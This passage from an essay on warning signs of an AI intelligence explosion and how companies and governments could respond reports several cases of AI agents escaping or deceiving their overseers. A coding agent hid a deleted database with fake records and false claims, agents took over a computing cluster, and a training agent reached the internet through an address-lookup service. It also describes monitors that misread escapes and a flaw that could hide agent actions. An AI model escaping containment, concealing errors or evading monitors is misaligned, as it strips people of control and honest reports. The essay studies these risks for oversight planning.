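If "takeoff" means self-accelerating progress, Altman's announcement was premature. More than a year later, Chan and colleagues did not think AI research had reached that point, and even the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic began four months after his post. If "takeoff" means only that AI had entered a period of gradual but historic change, Altman may have been right, but it is hard to say what would have shown him wrong. He also runs a company that benefits when investors believe such announcements, which gave people a reason to discount this one.

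The second case looked more dramatic. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote while people watched. People soon shared screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and proposing to talk in private. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity.

Within days, the security company Wiz found that one of the site's databases was exposed. It showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 each. The site had no way to check whether a post came from an AI agent or a person using a script, and people could also tell their agents what to write. Some of the conversations may have been real exchanges between AI systems, but an observer could not tell which.

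Even if every post had been genuine, Moltbook would have been poor evidence of a singularity. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines becoming conscious, so they can write posts like these without improving themselves. Nothing on the site showed that AI research had become faster. The rising share of AI-led research at Anthropic was less dramatic but far more relevant evidence.

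People could also have drawn the wrong lesson from Moltbook. Less than six months later, OpenAI's agents did coordinate online in the attack on Hugging Face. That wasn't a singularity either, but anyone who in February had dismissed talk of agents conspiring online as theatre would have been slow to take the attack seriously.

### What one alarm should change

An alarm that sometimes goes off falsely can still be useful, but its false alarms limit how much one alert should change people's minds. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The numbers here are invented.

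Suppose that before any alarm, there is a 2% chance that a runaway has begun. If it has, the alarm goes off 80% of the time. If it hasn't, the alarm still goes off 10% of the time. In 1,000 such situations:

- A runaway has begun in 20, and the alarm goes off in 16 of them.
- No runaway has begun in 980, and the alarm goes off in 98 of them.

The alarm therefore goes off 114 times, and 16 of those are real:

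16 ÷ 114 ≈ 14%

The chance of a runaway is now 14%, seven times what it was before, and that may be enough to justify acting even though the alarm is probably false. Suppose that ignoring a real runaway would do ten times as much harm as a pause, and that a pause would prevent that harm. Pausing then makes sense when the chance of a runaway exceeds 10%, so people should pause at 14%.

The answer also depends on what people believed beforehand. The next table uses the same alarm for three people with different starting beliefs. It assumes further alarms are independent, meaning a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

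| Belief before any alarm | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 34% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% | 91% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 99% |

After one alarm, the person in the last row thinks a runaway has probably begun, while the person in the first row still thinks it very unlikely. They agree on how reliable the alarm is, and neither has made a mistake. More evidence brings them closer together, but it takes time to collect. If each alarm came from a separate quarterly report, the third would arrive six months after the first. If all three reports relied on the same faulty benchmark, they would provide little more evidence than one.

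Reducing false alarms would help more than making the alarm louder. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, a single alarm would raise the estimated probability of an intelligence explosion from 2% to 62%. But nobody can measure that rate without past intelligence explosions to check the alarm against.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

One remedy is to agree on a threshold before seeing the data. For example, a company and a government could agree to treat AI progress as an acceleration if it reaches twice its earlier pace, whatever they think of it at the time. Anyone who called for action could then point to the rule instead of defending a personal judgement, which is what Grace thinks a fire alarm lets people do.

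Agreeing in advance on which measurement would be worrying would be most useful for people with different theories, since they can do it without agreeing on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. It is also easier to get an honest answer before anyone knows who will be embarrassed by the result.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, and another suggested also asking how much warning it would give. The second question matters just as much, because even a threshold that everyone accepts is useless if progress crosses it a week before the point of no return.

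Even with a threshold, people can dispute the measurement instead of what it means. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 against a threshold of 2, and the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish the two. If crossing the threshold would hurt the company, it has a reason to prefer the lower figure, especially if it does the measuring.

People can also decide afterwards that they chose the wrong threshold. Yudkowsky says that some people had named a computer victory at Go as a sign that AGI was near. When the program AlphaGo won, anyone could say that Go had turned out to be easier than expected. That is sometimes fair, because a threshold chosen in advance can be a bad one. But one reader of the essay had listed Go beforehand as something that could change his mind, and he wrote that AlphaGo's win made him far more worried.

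### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they watch for an attack, because each sign may have an innocent explanation. Troops near a border, for example, may be there for an exercise. After the Second World War, American analysts developed a method called indications and warning, in which they list the signs of an attack beforehand and then watch for signs that appear together.

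*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applies the method to AI. It distinguishes between an indicator, a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication, documented evidence that it has occurred. For example, AI systems hiding their mistakes is an indicator, and an indication would be a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover it up, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

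Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a system's behaviour. The evidence then determines a warning level:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
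| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms that no longer work, and large-scale harm that people have few ways to contain |

Unlike a single threshold, a scale of levels lets several weak signs count together. It also lets officials prepare a different response for each level, so they don't have to choose between doing nothing and declaring an emergency. Level 5 would be too late for a warning because corrections no longer work by then, so officials have to make the useful decisions at lower levels.

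Analysts would still disagree about the level. For the Hugging Face attack, one analyst might see three indicators, plus concealment and harm, and argue for level 4. Another might put the attack at level 1 or 2 because it started in a controlled test. The method makes it easier to see what they disagree about, but someone still has to decide the level.

The scale has a more basic weakness for detecting a singularity, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed it for AI systems that escape control, not for AI research that speeds up. Self-improvement appears only as a future scenario under drift, and the signs they list for it include unrecorded changes to a model and unexpected retraining. If a company deliberately used its AI systems to develop their successors and recorded every change, there would be nothing unauthorised to report, so the research could go ten times as fast without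 raising the warning level.

Analysts could fix this by adding indicators of pace, such as the share of research that AI systems lead or the time between one model and the next. Those indicators would need their own thresholds, and most of the data is available only to the companies.

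## What a response needs and how long it takes

Response time, the last of the four delays, depends mostly on how many people have to agree. A few engineers can stop a training run, but a treaty needs governments that trust each other or can check on each other.

### From one training run to a treaty

The table lists six kinds of response, roughly from quickest to slowest. AI companies have taken the first three. Nobody has tried the others against a runaway AI system, so their times are rough judgements.

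| Response | Who can take it | What has to exist first | Time to take effect | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Staff on duty | A monitor and a stop command that works | Minutes to hours | When copies run elsewhere, or the system can block the command |
| Withdraw a model from internal use | The company's managers | A list of everything the model is doing | Hours to days | As above, or when staff can't do without the model |
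| Pause work across a company | The company's leaders | Rules for when to pause and when to resume | Days | When a rival has an equally capable system |
| Pause several companies together | Their leaders | A shared trigger and a way to check that everyone has stopped | Weeks or more, less if agreed beforehand | When a company outside the group catches up |
| Order data centres to stop certain work | Governments and operators | Legal power and records of who runs what | Days if rehearsed, otherwise much longer | When copies run abroad or on machines nobody has listed |
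| Agree on limits between states | Governments | Ways to verify what the other side is doing | Months to years | When a government no longer controls the systems in its own country |

The most direct way to slow a software explosion would be to withdraw the model from internal use, because the feedback depends on the model's own research. In the growth equation, effective research labour would fall from millions of AI workers to a few thousand people. The company would keep the model and could put it back to work later.

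The quick actions affect the fewest machines, though. If someone has copied the weights to machines outside the company, stopping the original does not stop the copies. Other operators would have to find them, and if the copies were in several countries, the governments would have to cooperate. A late warning can therefore leave people with only the slow responses.

An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that models with public weights were about four months behind the best private ones. With a gap that size, if a company took five months to act on a dangerous ability it had discovered, anyone with enough chips might by then be able to run a similar system, even if the company's own system had never escaped.

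### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after their AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. The table gives the dates of three pauses.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 11 July | April | 20 September |
| Company noticed | 20 July | 23 July | About 15 minutes after the event |
| First action | Began the same day | Same day | Run stopped about 2.5 hours after the alert |
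| Work resumed | After two weeks for some training; 28 August for the largest planned run | By 31 August for external tests, according to Reuters | 1 October |

In the summer case, OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed the work one job at a time to decide what could safely restart. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it discovered the Hugging Face attack.

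This was a partial stop. OpenAI itself wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

On 23 July, Anthropic began to review its transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed, although Gizmodo found no date in the company's announcement for when it resumed. According to OODA Loop, some of the riskiest training was still on hold, pending manual review or better monitoring.

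In both summer cases the companies acted within a day of noticing, but OpenAI took nine days to notice and Anthropic took about three months. In the September case, acting took longer than noticing.

By then OpenAI had a new rule. If its monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they would page the staff responsible, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. They did not have to prove that the danger was real before pausing.

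On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to work out offline who had written a blog post. It found that a service for looking up internet addresses would pass messages to the outside, and used it to ask a public chatbot for help. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 15 minutes later and a person began to look at it three minutes after that. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped within 45 minutes of the breach, but it continued for about two hours beyond that. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown failed and staff had to end the run by hand.

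OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route, and its monitors had underrated the severity of some of them. Sometimes the monitors had taken an agent's failure to get the answer it was seeking as a sign that it hadn't got out. People can therefore misread an alarm even if they have agreed on a threshold in advance and rehearsed the response.

OpenAI then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the escape was the first the company had reported since it announced its new safeguards on 18 August, and takes it as a sign that the safeguards were insufficient. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after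 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think that the pause was still on.

The three cases are good evidence that a company can stop its own work within hours or days of noticing a problem. Even the 2.5 hours in September would take up very little of the 1.6 months left after the ninth doubling in the seventeen-month example. But every alarm was about a break-in or an escape, which nobody at the company wanted. In a runaway, the first sign might be unusually good research results, and a company would find it much harder to stop work on the grounds that it was going well.

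No one has reported that any of the agents tried to prevent the stop. OpenAI's staff could still give commands to the machines, but that isn't guaranteed, since agents had taken over one of the company's computing clusters in July. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and said that none had given agents an easy way to escape without its monitors detecting them.

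Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

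### Getting others to stop

A pause by one company delays an intelligence explosion only until a rival catches up. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. If the rival continues at the same pace, it reaches the leader's position after two months, and the other four months of the pause add no further delay.

The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped, but each company was responding to its own incidents. The pauses had no common trigger or agreed end date, and neither company could verify that the other had stopped. A coordinated pause needs a common trigger, an agreed end date and a way to verify that each company has stopped. Verification is the hardest of the three to provide, because a data centre looks much the same from outside after it switches from research to serving customers.

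In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined their case and found that "pacing" could mean many policies. It proposes an if-then version, in which analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to making existing AI more widely useful.

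Under this plan the chips would keep working, which would make the stop cheaper but harder to check, because an inspector would have to tell one kind of computation from another. IFP therefore proposes that the government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Until such tools exist, each side in an agreement would have to trust much of what the other told it.

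Orders to data centres pose a similar difficulty. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work out procedures with operators and companies for pausing specific AI research jobs. Without such procedures, an operator might know which customer had rented the machines but not which jobs were research. It could cut power to the whole building, but that would also stop every other customer's work.

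Three arrangements made or promised in 2026 would help somewhat.

- **Evaluators inside companies.** In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed itself to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. METR had already begun its assessment at Anthropic, and it carried out the pilot review at OpenAI with Redwood. Evaluators can shorten the reporting delay, but a right to look is not a power to stop anything.
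- **The White House accord.** On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Because it is voluntary, it gives nobody the power to halt a company's work.
- **The US-China channel.** On 25 September, the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported. A government could use the channel to warn the other of an accident or ask about one. It sets no limits on research.

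IFP wants American officials to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Earlier agreements between rivals suggest how long that could take. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when both sides had good reason to hurry, the United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months to agree on a direct communications link. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, nearly five years after talks began. Eight months is more than two fifths of the time before the model's limit in the seventeen-month example.

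Legislation has barely begun. Semafor reported in September that two American lawmakers had introduced the first bill to pause AI development, though Semafor called the bill largely symbolic.

### What could be ready beforehand

When a response is slow, most of the time goes into decisions that people could have made before the alarm, such as who has the authority to act, what evidence is enough, whom to call, and what would allow work to restart. Chan and colleagues want governments to keep emergency plans for several cases, including loss of control, sudden unemployment and conflict between states. They also suggest limiting how much AI capability may increase in a given period. A company that reached the limit would have to wait, even if nobody had proved that an intelligence explosion had begun.

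To use invented numbers, suppose a rule allowed software quality to double at most once every three months without a fresh review. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, the rule would never require a review. In the seventeen-month example, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, so the company would have to stop for review about 10.5 months after the start, with 8.2 months left. As with any threshold, the company and the regulator could still dispute the measurement.

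War games can show where a plan would stall, for example because officials don't know whom to call or argue too long before deciding. Chan and colleagues recommend simulating an intelligence explosion, and cite as one example *Infinite potential*, a March 2026 RAND Corporation report on an exercise about a surprise in cyberspace. Companies would also need drills on real machines, because a game can't show whether the technical means of stopping a system would work. A drill might have caught a fault like OpenAI's failed shutdown.

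Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations of this kind. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Others cover intelligence on foreign AI projects, defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and export controls on chips. IFP argues that a longer American lead would leave more time to manage the risks. The calculation for the two-month lead supports this, but only if the leader uses the extra time to slow down. The export controls may also make China less willing to cooperate.

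IFP chose measures that would be worth having, or at least cost little, even if automated research turned out to be less dangerous than feared. Work on them can therefore start before people agree about the danger. But this criterion also excludes the most forceful options, such as a standing legal power to halt research, and a short window for response may require those.

### Could AI speed up the overseers?

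Comparing fast machines with slow officials may be partly unfair, because the officials will have machines too. In the September incident, automated monitors raised the alert in 15 minutes, probably far sooner than people reading logs could have. But the run ended about two and three quarter hours after the agent's first contact with the outside, so instant detection would have shortened the delay by only 15 minutes. The rest of the delay came from a failed mechanism and from people deciding what to do.

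OpenAI's attack teams are a better example, since AI agents found weaknesses in its defences that people had missed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger. AI sped up the discovery of the flaw, which led to the release of a fix that had been ready for months.

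Li and colleagues examine the race in general terms. In their model, a company assigns a fixed share of its AI workforce, θ (theta), to oversight research, and the rest to making AI more capable. Oversight capability, S, then grows according to an equation of the same form as the one for software quality:

dS/dt = c_S × S^(1 − β_S) × (θ × k × A)^(λ_S)

Here λ_S (what extra labour adds) and β_S (how quickly ideas get harder to find) are the oversight versions of λ and β, and c_S is a constant. More capable AI therefore helps the overseers as well. Whether they keep up in the long run depends on how λ_S − β_S compares with ε, the same difference for capability research, which is 0.39 in the example:

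- If λ_S − β_S is smaller than ε, oversight falls ever further behind capability, whatever fixed share the company chooses.
- If it is larger, oversight eventually pulls ahead, again whatever the share.
- If the two are equal, the share decides. When the two fields are alike in every other respect, a share of 20% leaves oversight at about 15% of capability, and a share of 50% makes them equal.

A large budget alone doesn't ensure that oversight keeps up with capability. Suppose λ_S is 1.40, the same as for capability, but ideas for oversight run out somewhat faster, with β_S at 1.2. Then λ_S − β_S is 0.2, and oversight falls behind even with 90% of the workforce. Nobody has measured these values for oversight research, and Li and colleagues suggest measuring them.

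The result describes what happens as capability approaches infinity, but people would reach the point of no return long before that. In the meantime, the share of AI workers assigned to oversight matters a great deal, because those workers are no longer making AI more capable. In the model, assigning a share θ to oversight multiplies the time to the limit by (1 − θ)^(−λ). The next table applies this formula to the smooth version of the example.

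| Share of AI workforce on oversight | Months until the model's limit |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| 10% | 19.3 |
| 20% | 22.8 |
| 50% | 43.9 |

A company that gave a fifth of its AI workforce to oversight would gain about six months, even if the oversight research achieved nothing. This assumes the high estimate of λ, which makes the time 37% longer. If λ were 1, the time would be 25% longer.

Assigning a larger share of the workforce to oversight as capability rises could prevent the singularity by holding growth to an exponential rate. With the same values of λ and β, the share would have to reach 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good. Even exponential growth wouldn't guarantee adequate oversight. Li and colleagues construct a case in which capability grows exponentially and oversight still falls behind, although nearly the whole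 workforce ends up on it.

The model also assumes that AI workers can produce S reliably, whereas Chan and colleagues call the dependable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. Some responses also can't happen at machine speed. AI might design a vaccine as fast as another AI designs a virus, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one by one. A government that used AI to draft an emergency order in a minute would still need someone with the authority to sign it.

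### False alarms and emergency powers

The 2026 pauses give some idea of what is lost by stopping when nothing is wrong. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work. Anthropic had assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy since April, giving that work priority over research where necessary.

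The hypothetical alarm in the previous section gave about six false alarms for every real runaway. If each false alarm led to an 11-day pause like OpenAI's, a company would lose 67 days of work for each real runaway it caught. That loss seems small compared with losing control. But the company would bear nearly all of the loss while everyone else shared the benefit, so it would be tempted to set the alarm's threshold too high. IFP accordingly warns against policies that put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

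A pause can also harm other people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes the effects of suspending Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, soon after the company opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations. Security firms use such models to find weaknesses before attackers do, so withdrawing one could make some networks less safe. Pauses can also interrupt research meant to make AI safe. OpenAI moved its safety work to the new, more secure systems first so that work could restart sooner.

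A government with the power to stop AI research could use it for other purposes. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets a government slow down every company except one it favours. That company could then gain a lead that no rival, court or legislature could challenge, which is one of the outcomes an emergency power should prevent. A government might also halt private research and continue its own in secret. A false alarm could therefore lead to war if a foreign government suspected this and attacked the data centres.

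Having no powers ready also carries a risk of abuse. IFP expects that after serious harm, voters and politicians would demand immediate action, and that officials without a plan might choose something crude, such as a ban on data centres.

Safeguards against abuse usually involve asking more people, which takes time. If a court had to approve an order before it took effect, a two-week hearing would delay the response by two weeks. To avoid this delay, officials could be allowed to act first, for a few days, once a published threshold that applies to every company is met. The order would then lapse unless a court or legislature renewed it. The review would not slow the response, though officials could still misuse those few days and a real emergency might outlast them.
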